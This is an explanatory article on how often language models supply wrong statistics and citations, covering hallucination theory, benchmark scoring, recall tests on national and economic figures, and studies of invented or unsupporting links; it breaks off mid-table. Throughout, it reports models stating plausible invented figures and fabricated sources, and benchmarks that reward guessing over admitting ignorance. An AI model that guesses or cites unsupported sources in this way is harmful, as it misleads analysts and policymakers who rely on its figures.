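# How Reliable Are Statistics Supplied by Language Models? Checking Figures Used in Forecasts and Policy Analysis

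## What can be wrong with a figure from a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Forecasters and policy analysts now ask systems that run on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for statistics, including growth rates, accident rates and counts of past events. A *supplied figure* is any number that a model gives in an answer or writes into a longer document. Many supplied figures are right, but others are wrong in ways that are not obvious to the reader, and these errors carry over into forecasts that start from them.

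Take a question of the sort that forecasting tournaments ask. Will a particular robotaxi fleet, whose cars drive themselves with nobody at the wheel, have a crash in which someone dies within the next twelve months? No one can look the answer up, but an analyst can build one out of parts, and would probably ask a model for most of these:

- how many miles the fleet has driven without a human driver, and how many it will drive in the coming year
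- how many fatal crashes it has had so far
- how often human drivers have fatal crashes, per mile, on the kind of streets the fleet uses
- how the fleet compares with human drivers on less severe crashes, which are common enough to count

The miles are the *exposure*, meaning the amount of activity over which events are counted. Exposure is the denominator of a rate, so a count of crashes means little without it. Cars run by Waymo, the largest robotaxi company in the United States, had driven 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, notes in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that companies must report their crashes but not their miles. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot tell how often the other companies' cars crash. Miles are also an imperfect measure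 of exposure. Driverless cars often travel empty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in its coverage of the IIHS study. Nobody inside the car can be injured on those trips.

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened in a class of similar cases, and forecasters use it as a starting point before they adjust for the particulars. In a made-up example where 4 out of 20 comparable fleets had a fatal crash in a given year, the base rate is 20%. The *Brier score* measures how accurate forecasts were by taking the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and averaging it over questions. Lower is better. Someone who says 20% scores 0.04 if the year passes without a fatal crash and 0.64 if there is one. Someone who says 50% to every question scores 0.25.

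### Where the number comes from

A model can arrive at a number in four ways. In *recall*, it produces the figure from what it learned in training, without a search or database. In *retrieval*, the system around the model fetches a web page, document or database record, and the model takes the figure from there. In *calculation*, the model works out the figure from other numbers. For example, the IIHS researchers counted 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles, so a model can calculate a rate of 1.28 per million miles even if no source states it. In *estimation*, the model produces a figure that it can't recall, retrieve or calculate. If a fleet's owner has never published its mileage, there is no published crash rate to find, but a model asked for the rate may well give a number with two decimal places.

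Forecasters estimate all the time, and a rough guess based on the size of a fleet can be useful if it is labelled as a guess. But a language model can use the same wording for a figure whatever its origin. "The fleet has driven about 127 million miles" might come from memory, a web page, a calculation or a guess with little basis, and neither decimal places nor a confident tone shows which.

A link is limited evidence of where a figure came from. A system may run a search, find nothing useful and supply a figure from memory, or it may combine two numbers it fetched into a third that appears on neither page. Asking the model where it got the figure produces more generated text, which may not match what happened. If a product shows a log of its searches and the pages it opened, the log is better evidence, but it shows only which numbers were available to the model, not which one it used.

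### Why recall produces plausible wrong numbers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to give Adam Kalai's birthday, as a day and month, only if it knew it. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. They also asked three popular models, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Their answers included the years 2002, 2005 and 2007, but the dissertation dates from 2001. All three years are plausible for finishing a doctorate, so a reader could not tell from the answers alone that they were wrong.

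Their explanation covers the two stages of training. In the first stage, *pretraining*, the developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to text like the text it learned from. This works very well for spelling, which follows patterns with endless examples, but not for birthdays, which follow no pattern. From thousands of other people's birthdays, a model can learn that the answer looks like a date, but not which date, so it gives a wrong date about the same probability as the right one.

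Kalai and his co-authors make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. Any model that can write can also judge, since one can simply count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above some threshold. So writing cannot be the easier task, and the bound they derive is roughly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging

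Two corrections are subtracted from the right-hand side. The first depends on the ratio of valid to invalid answers, and it is tiny for birthdays because there are 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The second measures *miscalibration*, or how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies, and the paper argues that ordinary pretraining keeps it small.

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of items seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample missed. The model could easily get the birthday wrong for someone mentioned only in one obituary, but not for Einstein.

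Statistics are more predictable than birthdays but less predictable than spelling. A country's headline death toll appears in thousands of articles, while the crash rate of one city in one quarter may appear only in a single table in a single PDF, much like a birthday that appears only in an obituary. But this year's number usually resembles last year's. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, lists quarterly road death rates back to 2014 in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026), and all of them are between 0.99 and 1.44 deaths per 100 million miles. A model that has learned this range but not the rate for a particular quarter can produce a number that few people would question. That number will probably be closer to the truth than a randomly guessed birthday would be, which also makes the error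 harder to catch. Models also sometimes reproduce mistakes in their training text.

None of this makes wrong numbers inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never invent a figure. Developers also train their models further after pretraining, partly to reduce false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing survives this training because most benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare their models) reward it. These benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined score this way, and the tenth gives "I don't know" partial credit at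 best. *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language account from OpenAI, where three of the four authors worked, also argues that scoreboards that count only accuracy encourage developers to build models that guess.

As a remedy, the 2025 paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering improves a model's expected score only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3. The version published in *Nature* in May 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, keeps both halves of the argument.

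The pretraining result is a theorem, but it is about idealised facts. The grading argument shows that guessing is the best strategy on such tests, which is a good reason to expect models to guess, but it does not measure how much of any particular model's guessing comes from the tests. Neither gives an error rate for, say, road statistics from a current model. That rate has to be measured, and measured rates differ widely between models and between kinds of question.

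### What a statistic has to specify

Even when a model gives a real figure, the analyst has to know exactly what it measures. For example, Waymo lists four crash rates for human drivers on a single page, all per million miles and all for the areas where it operates: 0.21 for crashes with a serious injury or a death, 1.06 for crashes that set off an airbag in the driver's own vehicle, 1.61 for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 3.77 for crashes with any reported injury. The largest is 18 times the smallest. Only the 3.77 is adjusted upward for injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Figures with the same label can also differ. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues used an any-injury benchmark of 2.80 when they compared Waymo with human drivers in three cities through October 2023.

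A *specification* is the full statement of what a statistic measures: its quantity, unit, population, place, period, definition and vintage. The *vintage* is the release the figure comes from, which matters because statistical agencies revise their numbers after first publishing them.

A traffic fatality rate depends on its unit and on which deaths it counts. In November 2026, NHTSA reported a US rate of 1.02 for the first half of the year in a press release headed *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The text of the release gives no unit for the 1.02. Readers have to look in the agency's technical summaries for the unit and the rule on which deaths count. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, reported a US rate of 1.12 for the same six months in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, because it counts more kinds of death.

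| Part | What the 1.02 measures | A neighbouring figure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Deaths divided by miles driven | 16,750, the number of deaths on its own |
| Unit | Per 100 million vehicle miles | 0.0102, the same rate per million miles |
| Population | Motor vehicles of all kinds; the dead include people outside the vehicles | Waymo's human benchmarks, which cover passenger vehicles only |
| Place | United States | 0.47 in Minnesota and 1.60 in Mississippi (first quarter) |
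| Period | January to June 2026 | 0.99 for January to March |
| Definition | Death within 30 days of a crash on a public road | 1.12, from the National Safety Council: within 100 days, private roads included |
| Vintage | Early projection, November 2026 | For the first half of 2025: 1.06 at first, 1.05 a year later |

Some of these differences hardly matter. The revision in the last row, for example, raised the estimate for early 2025 only from the 17,140 deaths that NHTSA first announced to 17,175. Others matter a good deal for the robotaxi question. The 1.02 figure counts deaths, whereas the question is about fatal crashes, and one crash can kill several people. The figure also includes deaths on freeways, where Waymo did not run its driverless cars during the years the IIHS studied, 2021 to 2024. An analyst who gets only "1.02" from a language model would not see any of these differences.

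### Five faults

With a specification, a reader can check a supplied figure for five specific faults.

- Wrong value: a model gives Waymo's driverless mileage through June 2026 as 217.3 million, when the company reports 271.3 million.
- Mismatched figure, a real number that measures something other than what the analyst asked: a model gives 0.21 per million miles as the human rate of fatal crashes, when that rate also covers crashes with serious injuries.
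- Outdated figure: in late 2026 a model gives Waymo's total as 127 million miles, which was correct through September 2025.
- No source: a model states that human drivers have 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, and nothing shows who counted them, where or when.
- A source that does not support the figure: a model gives 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles and links to the NHTSA release, which has 1.02.

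A figure can have a fault in the number itself (it is wrong, mismatched or outdated) or in the evidence for it (the source is missing or unhelpful), and either can occur without the other. A model that answers "271.3 million miles" from memory, with no link, gives a correct figure without a source. When Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, reported the IIHS results, it gave Waymo's rate as 1.28 crashes per million vehicle miles but left out "million" from the human rate, giving it as 4.06 crashes "per VMT", or per vehicle mile. A model that copied the human rate and linked to the article would cite its source faithfully but overstate the rate by a factor of a million. Readers would notice an error that large, but an error by a factor of two would be much easier to miss.

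The outdated mileage figure can also have a correct citation. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) supports both the figure of 127 million miles and its date, but the total had more than doubled nine months later.

Mismatched figures are the errors that a reader who follows the link is most likely to miss, because the number does appear in the source. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how much new money had flowed into a category of Indian investment funds, and supplied a record with one figure in a field named "growth". That figure was the month's change in the funds' total assets. The model copied it correctly but reported it as the inflow, which made the inflow 2.9 times too large.

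Some of these faults are related. A figure with no source cannot also have a source that fails to support it, and whether a figure is wrong or mismatched depends on what the analyst asked for. For example, 1.12 is the National Safety Council's death rate, so it is wrong if the analyst asked for NHTSA's. If a figure disagrees with the official table, analysts should check whether it uses a different definition, place or period before concluding that it is fabricated.

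## Figures given from memory: how often they are wrong, and which ones

Language models recall some official statistics almost perfectly and get others wrong nine times in ten, so a single overall error rate doesn't help much in checking a particular figure. Knowing which kinds of figure models tend to recall well helps more, and tests from 2025 and 2026 give a fair idea of which those are.

### The same questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States

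Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, tested eight models on 100 questions about national statistics, mostly on population and health. A typical question would be what Nigeria's total fertility rate was in 2023. Statistics experts and native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote the questions in those languages and translated them into English. The researchers also asked each question about the United Kingdom and the United States, using all five languages for every country, which made 1,500 answers per model. Because the questions are nearly the same for each country, a gap between countries should reflect what the models can recall, not how hard the questions are.

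On the Nigerian questions in English, Grok 4.6 got 29% right, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 got 28%, and the other five models got between 11% and 18%. The best result for Nigeria in any language was 31%, from GPT-5.6 in Igbo. The three leading models got 66–79% right on the same questions about the UK and the US, so even there they missed roughly a fifth to a third of the answers.

How much these percentages mean depends on how the answers were marked. For Nigeria, the question writers took the reference answers from official publications. For the UK and the US, an AI research assistant looked up the official figures, and the question writers checked and corrected them. Claude Opus 5 then compared every model's answers, including its own, with the references, and no person checked its marks. This is probably a small problem, because comparing two numbers leaves little room for favouritism, and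 Claude Opus 5 did not score higher than GPT-5.6 or Grok 4.6 on the Nigerian questions in English. It was told to accept rounding, such as 89% for 88.9%, and to mark refusals as wrong. If a model scored 28%, the other 72% of its answers may therefore include refusals as well as false numbers, although the prompt asked for only the answer, which does little to encourage refusals.

The choice of questions is a bigger weakness. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 draw on one report, the 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey, which came out in 2025. A model whose training text ended too early, or didn't include that report, would fail most of the test. Afolabi and colleagues reject the idea that the models' training ended too early, because the models did about as badly on the 2006 census (9.2% right) as on the 2024 survey (8.6%). But only three questions concern the 2006 census, so the comparison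 is weak.

The same team's larger test is more convincing. They asked Claude Opus 5 a set of 6,689 questions in English about all 54 African countries. It answered 98% of the politics questions correctly and 96% of the culture questions, but only 26% of the statistics questions. The reference values for the statistics in this test came directly from the databases of the World Bank and the Demographic and Health Surveys programme, so nobody could have miscopied them. Official sources often disagree, however, and the researchers used only one for each indicator. Claude Opus 5, which again graded its own answers, may therefore have marked some genuine figures from other sources as wrong.

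Models answer questions about African capitals, presidents and landmarks almost flawlessly, but testing them on these tells you almost nothing about how well they recall infant mortality rates. The gap between general facts and statistics also appears outside Africa. Afolabi and colleagues cite *LocalBench* (2025), a test about US counties, in which Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker reported 56.8% accuracy on narrative questions and less than 15.5% on numerical ones.

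Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models do so much worse on numbers because of the form in which the numbers appear. Every figure in their test is public, but most are in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mainly from running prose. The NaijaFacts team did not test this explanation directly, but it fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about facts that appear only once in the training text. The amount of text about a country can't be the whole explanation. There is far more online about the US than about the UK, yet the eight models averaged 50% on the US questions and 49% on the British ones, compared with 20% on the Nigerian ones. Perhaps the amount of text stops mattering once a country's statistics are well enough covered.

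The models also scored lower when asked in Yorùbá instead of English, by 22–24 points on the UK and US questions and by 9 points on the Nigerian ones, where their English scores were already lower. Letting them answer the Yorùbá questions in English raised their scores by only about 2 points. An analyst who works in a language with little text online may therefore get worse figures than a colleague who asks the same question in English.

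### How far off the numbers are

Marking answers right or wrong hides the size of the errors, which matters to forecasters. A fertility rate of 4.7 instead of 4.8 would be marked wrong but would rarely change a forecast.

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) measured the size of recall errors for four well-known US series. They asked the original June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without internet access, for the value of each series in every quarter back to the 1940s. They asked ten times for each quarter, averaged the answers, and compared the averages with today's official values.

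The table gives the typical error in percentage points, measured as the *root mean squared error*. This is the square root of the average squared error, which gives large misses extra weight. The growth rates are annualised, meaning they show how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace.

| Decade | Unemployment rate | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
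|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

For unemployment in the 2010s, the model was practically as good as the official figures. For GDP growth it was off by about a point, in a decade when the economy grew a little over 2% a year. All four series are famous, so fame can't explain the difference. Unemployment changes slowly, so a model with a rough memory of the period will get close to the right number, but GDP growth can change a lot from one quarter to the next. The model reproduced the booms and recessions but missed many of these quarterly changes, so its figures were smoother than the real ones. The table's results are based on averages of ten answers, which removes some of the noise, so a single answer would tend to be less accurate than the table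 suggests. Repeated answers about GDP growth in the same quarter typically differed by most of a percentage point.

The errors shrink towards the present in every column. This may be because the internet holds much more text about recent decades, but Crane and colleagues note that the economy was also more volatile in the early decades. A model that smooths out fluctuations would make larger errors for those decades even if it remembered every period equally well.

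The model's errors roughly doubled for most of the series over the year or so before April 2024, when its training data ended. The number of quarters is small, but a plausible explanation is that the training data contains fewer mentions of recent figures, because books and papers repeat a figure months or years after it first appears in the news. The researchers also asked about quarters up to 2027. The model supplied figures for those too, since the prompt told it always to answer and not to give ranges. Its written reasoning showed that these were forecasts, but someone who copied only the final number could have mistaken it for a published statistic.

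For anyone who works with revised data, the study's most useful finding is that the model blended first-release and revised figures. When asked for the fully revised GDP figure, it gave answers best described as a weighted average of the two, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first release. When it was asked for the first release, the weights were about 66% on the first release and 34% on the revised figure.

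Suppose the first release put a quarter's growth at 1.0% and later revisions raised it to 3.0%. With those weights, the model would give about 2.2% when asked for the revised figure and about 1.7% when asked for the first one. The statistical agency never published either number, so an analyst who looks for the source table won't find one. The weights describe an average over 1980 to 2019 and don't predict any single answer, but they show how a recalled figure can be wrong without being a copy of another figure.

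The model seems to blend neighbouring quarters in the same way. It tended to give a higher figure for a quarter when growth in the next one was unexpectedly strong, even though the prompt told it to ignore later information. Crane and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the pattern appears only after they control for other factors, such as recent growth.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, and the error sizes in the table are out of date. According to the paper, Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) found more accurate recall in a similar exercise, which suggests that the model or the wording of the prompt makes a difference. The causes of the blending are more likely to have persisted, because text about GDP often doesn't make clear which release it refers to, and newer models learn from much the same kind of text.

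### Asking a chatbot for the official figure

Few analysts turn off web search before asking a question, so two tests of ordinary chatbots come closer to everyday use. But because those chatbots could search the web, the tests can't show whether a figure came from memory or from a search.

The better known one comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, warn that general-purpose AI tools often give figures that look reasonable and are wrong, and they offer a system that queries official databases instead. The economics blog Conversable Economist describes their experiment. They asked ChatGPT for a table of economic growth rates for the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, from 2018 to 2025. The prompt told it to take the data from the latest *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular survey of the world economy. They entered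 this prompt 25 times:

- ten times within one conversation, with 34% accuracy
- ten times in separate conversations, with 17% accuracy
- five times in one conversation with the *World Economic Outlook* itself loaded, with 14% accuracy

These percentages probably measure how many of the 56 individual growth rates in each table were correct. They can't be percentages of perfect tables, because ten tables can only give a multiple of 10% and five can only give a multiple of 20%. If they do measure individual growth rates, a person who asked once in a new conversation could expect about one number in six to be right.

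For most users, 17% is the relevant figure. Within a single conversation, ChatGPT can repeat its earlier tables, so ten answers are not ten independent attempts, and a good first table could raise the whole score. The result with the document loaded is surprising, but it rests on five prompts. It does show that attaching the right publication doesn't guarantee that the numbers come from it.

It is less clear what the test measured. Neither the IMF's summary nor the blog's account specifies which version of ChatGPT was used, whether it could search the web, or what counted as a correct answer. If it could search, it might have fetched an old edition of the *World Economic Outlook*, which would be a retrieval error. If it couldn't, it had to recall the numbers, and the "latest" edition might have come out after its training ended. If an answer of 2.1% counted as wrong when the IMF's figure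 was 2.2%, many of the errors would be too small to affect a decision. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT was an unreliable way to get figures from an IMF table, but weaker evidence of how often its memory fails.

An earlier example from the IMF shows that a wrong figure can look reasonable. In a presentation called *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, Tebrake (2025) showed a government debt figure of 117.1 from a generative AI tool. The October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* gave 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, which subtracts the government's financial assets. The tool's figure lies between the two, so someone who vaguely remembered either official number might well have accepted it.

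The other test comes from the UK's Market Research Society, in *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025). Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the UK's GDP growth in each quarter of 1973. They chose a year before the web because they assumed only a few specialist sites would have the numbers. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency, growth was 4.9%, 0.2%, −0.9% and −0.4%.

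In tests on 4 and 5 June 2025, only Google's Gemini got all four quarterly figures right on the first try. Microsoft's Copilot got all four wrong, then got all four right when given the same prompt again. ChatGPT was within 0.1 percentage points on every quarter but refused to answer the second time. Perplexity put the first quarter at 1.7% and gave different numbers on every run. Google's search summary gave 9.6% for the first quarter, which may be growth since a year earlier. Claude found the right sources but gave no figures. Nellis and Furness concluded that few answers were right and none were right repeatedly, although nearly all were believable.

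Most of these tools searched the web, and in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributes the errors mainly to search algorithms that picked old pages. The ONS had revised its figures for the first half of 1973 at some point between 2018 and 2025, and its site had two pages with different numbers for what seemed to be the same measure. Some of the "wrong" answers may therefore have been correct copies of outdated figures. The tools were also changing quickly. When Nellis and Furness returned to them in September, Google's products gave matching answers.

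Newer chatbots still give some outdated figures. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions about public life to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately but sometimes presented an old policy or figure as current.

In one part of the Market Research Society test, Nellis and Furness isolated recall by running Meta's model Llama offline, so that it had only its training to draw on. They asked it the question four times. For the first quarter of 1973 it gave 0.5%, −1.5%, −0.8% and −0.7%, the nearest of which was 4.4 points too low. None of its sixteen numbers matched the ONS figures, but all of them lay between −1.9% and 3.6%, a believable range for quarterly growth. That first quarter was exceptional, and a model that has learned only what growth rates usually look like will miss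 such quarters. This is a problem for forecasters, who often look up a historical figure because something unusual happened.

### A wrong number or "I don't know"

Of two models that recall the same number of facts, one may always give a plausible figure for the rest, while the other declines to answer. Most of the tests above don't distinguish between these models. NaijaFacts counts a refusal as an error, and the prompt in the Federal Reserve study didn't allow refusals.

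The testing firm Artificial Analysis does separate them, in a test called AA-Omniscience. Version 1.1 has 3,000 open-ended factual questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A model's *accuracy* is the share of all questions that it answers correctly. The firm defines the *hallucination rate* as the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of declining.

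In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, but this difference seems unlikely to explain so wide a spread.

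It is easy to misread these numbers. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. Its accuracy on the test was in fact the second highest of any model, behind only Claude Fable 5.2. The share of all questions that get a wrong answer is

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

and it depends heavily on how hard the questions are. The table uses invented accuracy figures for 1,000 questions.

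| Model and questions | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of 59%, familiar questions | 700 | 177 | 123 | 20% |
| Rate of 59%, obscure questions | 300 | 413 | 287 | 58% |
| Rate of 11%, obscure questions | 300 | 77 | 623 | 20% |

The last column excludes refusals, so it is the relevant one for an analyst who already has a figure from a model. On obscure questions, a figure from the model that guesses often is more likely wrong than right. A figure from the cautious model is wrong about one time in five, but most of the time that model gives no figure and the analyst has to look elsewhere, which is usually the better outcome.

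The rates also change quickly from one version to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy, but the rate then rose to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol is also the version of GPT-5.6 that Afolabi and colleagues tested, and it got 28 of the 100 Nigerian questions right in English. If it guessed on 92% of the other 72, it gave about 66 wrong answers and declined about six questions. This estimate combines two tests with different questions and prompts, so it gives only a rough idea of what an analyst who relied on that model for Nigerian health statistics would have received.

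Artificial Analysis has moved some way towards the penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Its separate AA-Omniscience Index rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise refusals. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the confidence threshold in Kalai and colleagues' formula is only 50%, which is low for a number that will go into a policy paper. The firm's main ranking also gives accuracy twice the weight of a low hallucination rate.

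Models don't reliably admit ignorance on everyday official questions either. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, and its collaborators compiled more than 22,000 artificial questions of the kind that citizens ask about public services, and compared models' answers with the government's website. The models, which included Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o, were generally accurate, but all of them had a "long tail" of seriously wrong answers. Most of the questions concern rules, not statistics, but some of the mistakes resemble the ones models make with statistics. For instance, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman in Scotland that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a real grant that isn't available there.

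The institute also found that the models were less accurate when researchers made them answer more briefly. Nobody in these tests checked whether the same holds for statistics, but if it does, asking a model for "just the number" makes a wrong figure more likely. A bare number also comes without the date, definition or caveat that the model might otherwise have included.

### Which figures to distrust most

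In the table below, only the row on place is based on a test that asked the same questions about different places. The other rows are based on comparisons in which several things differ at once, so they are more useful for deciding what to check first than for estimating the probability of error. The US unemployment rate for 2015 is about as safe as a recalled statistic gets, but some figures have both safer and riskier features. Last quarter's injury-crash rate for a single American city concerns a prominent country, but it is local, recent and open to revision.

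| Feature | Error less likely | Error more likely | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence of the place | The US or the UK | Nigeria, and probably most African countries | Afolabi and colleagues asked matched questions about three countries. The US did no better than the UK, so more text online doesn't always help. |
| Volatility of the series | Slow-moving levels, such as the unemployment rate | Quarterly growth rates, especially in unusual quarters | Crane and colleagues found this in a 2024 model. Offline Llama's answers for 1973 fit the pattern. |
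| Granularity | National headline figures | Figures for a county, a city or a small group | Indirect: *LocalBench* found low scores on county numbers but did not ask the same questions about the whole country. |
| Age | Recent years that many later texts discuss | The last months before training ended, anything later, and possibly distant decades | Crane and colleagues found larger errors at both ends, but the early decades were also more volatile. |
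| Revision | Figures that the agency rarely changes | GDP and other series with several releases | Crane and colleagues found blended releases. In the Market Research Society test, search tools picked up old ones. |

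## Figures that come with a citation: does the source say so?

Chatbots that search the web usually attach links to their answers. A citation is useless unless the page exists, is on the right topic and states the claim, even though a link makes a figure look safer than one from memory. The third condition is called *citation support*. For a statistic, it means that the page gives the same number for the same quantity, place and period.

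In the earlier example, a model gives 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles and links to NHTSA's press release, which has 1.02. The citation passes the first two tests because the release is a real page on this subject, but it fails the third because the figure is different. A link to an error page would have failed the first test, and a link to a page about child seats would have failed the second. A link to the National Safety Council's own page would have passed all three.

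Each test also takes longer than the one before. A program can check in a second whether a page opens, and a reader can see at a glance what the page is about, but finding one number in a long PDF can take several minutes. Models do well on the two quick tests and much worse on the slow one, so a reader who stops after the quick ones learns little about whether the source supports the figure.

### Links that lead nowhere

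Language models sometimes invent sources. In 2023 a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up, and invented references have since appeared in government reports. Web search doesn't entirely prevent this, even though it lets a system link to the pages it has found.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight were ordinary models with web search, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and two were *deep research agents*, which run many searches on their own and write a long report with citations. All ten answered questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks in English and Chinese. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the web addresses did not open, and the researchers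 judged that 3–13% had never existed.

Together, the two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, against 4.8% for the eight models with search. Google's agent invented 13.3% and OpenAI's only 3.5%, which is lower than six of the eight models. Google's agent also supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the combined figure mostly reflects that one product and isn't a good reason to distrust deep research agents in general. Google's agent cited about 113 addresses per question, so a single report would contain about 15 invented ones. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, while other agents may blend parts of several addresses into a new one, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the companies' systems.

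They also tested three later or more widely used models, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that experts had chosen in 32 fields. About 8% of the 168,021 links did not open. The rate was 5.4% in business, 6.2% in economics and 10.8% in healthcare and medicine, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 17.4%. Medical pages may move or disappear more often as guidelines change, so a dead medical link was not necessarily invented.

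### Invented pages and deleted pages

To tell the two apart, the researchers searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old copies of web pages, for each address that did not open. If they found a copy from any date, they counted the address as *stale*, meaning that a real page had gone offline. Otherwise, they counted it as invented.

The paper calls the resulting rates conservative lower bounds, but the method doesn't justify that. The method counts a real page as invented if the page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, which pushes the rate up. The paper acknowledges this error in a footnote and an appendix. Official statistics may be especially prone to it, because many databases build a page only when somebody requests a table, and an archive that follows links can easily miss such pages.

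A live page can also be misclassified as dead. The researchers counted failed connections as dead links, but when they retried a sample of 65 with a real browser, about half of the addresses belonged to sites that were still running.

The paper treats 3–13% as a lower bound mainly because it left out every page that refused access to its program, and some of those might have been invented. But the browser check also covered 383 refusals, and 99.7% of them came from working sites, so hardly any of the pages left out could have been invented. Some errors do make the estimate too low, for instance when an invented address happens to match something in the archive. But nothing in the paper shows that these outweigh the real pages that nobody archived, which make the estimate too high. The true figure could therefore be above or below the 3–13% range.

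About 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's agent were stale, so an analyst checking a figure could have found an old copy of most of these pages in the Wayback Machine, possibly with the number still in it. If there is no copy, the link provides no evidence for the figure, whether or not the model invented it.

Rao and colleagues have released a free program, *urlhealth*, that does both checks. It sorts links into live, dead but archived, probably invented, and unknown. They let three models use it while answering 435 questions, so the models could replace bad links before finishing. According to the paper's text, the share of bad links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's results table doesn't quite match. For GPT-5.1, it lists 0.6% dead links plus 1.8% probably invented ones, or 2.4% in all, which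 is still far below 16.0%.

The program could not classify another 10–20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visits. The program also needs a capable model. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the program had already flagged, in one case through 14 rounds of correction.

Above all, urlhealth tests only whether a page exists. A model may replace a dead link with a live page that doesn't contain the number. The citation then looks better, but the figure is no more reliable.

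### Links that work but do not support the claim

In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the consultancy PwC ran all three tests on reports by 14 models. They gave each model a web search tool and had it write reports with citations. A program then split the reports into sentences, matched each sentence to its link and fetched the page. A language model judged whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence, including any numbers and dates. The table shows seven of the eleven commercial models.

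| Model | Link works | Page is on the topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
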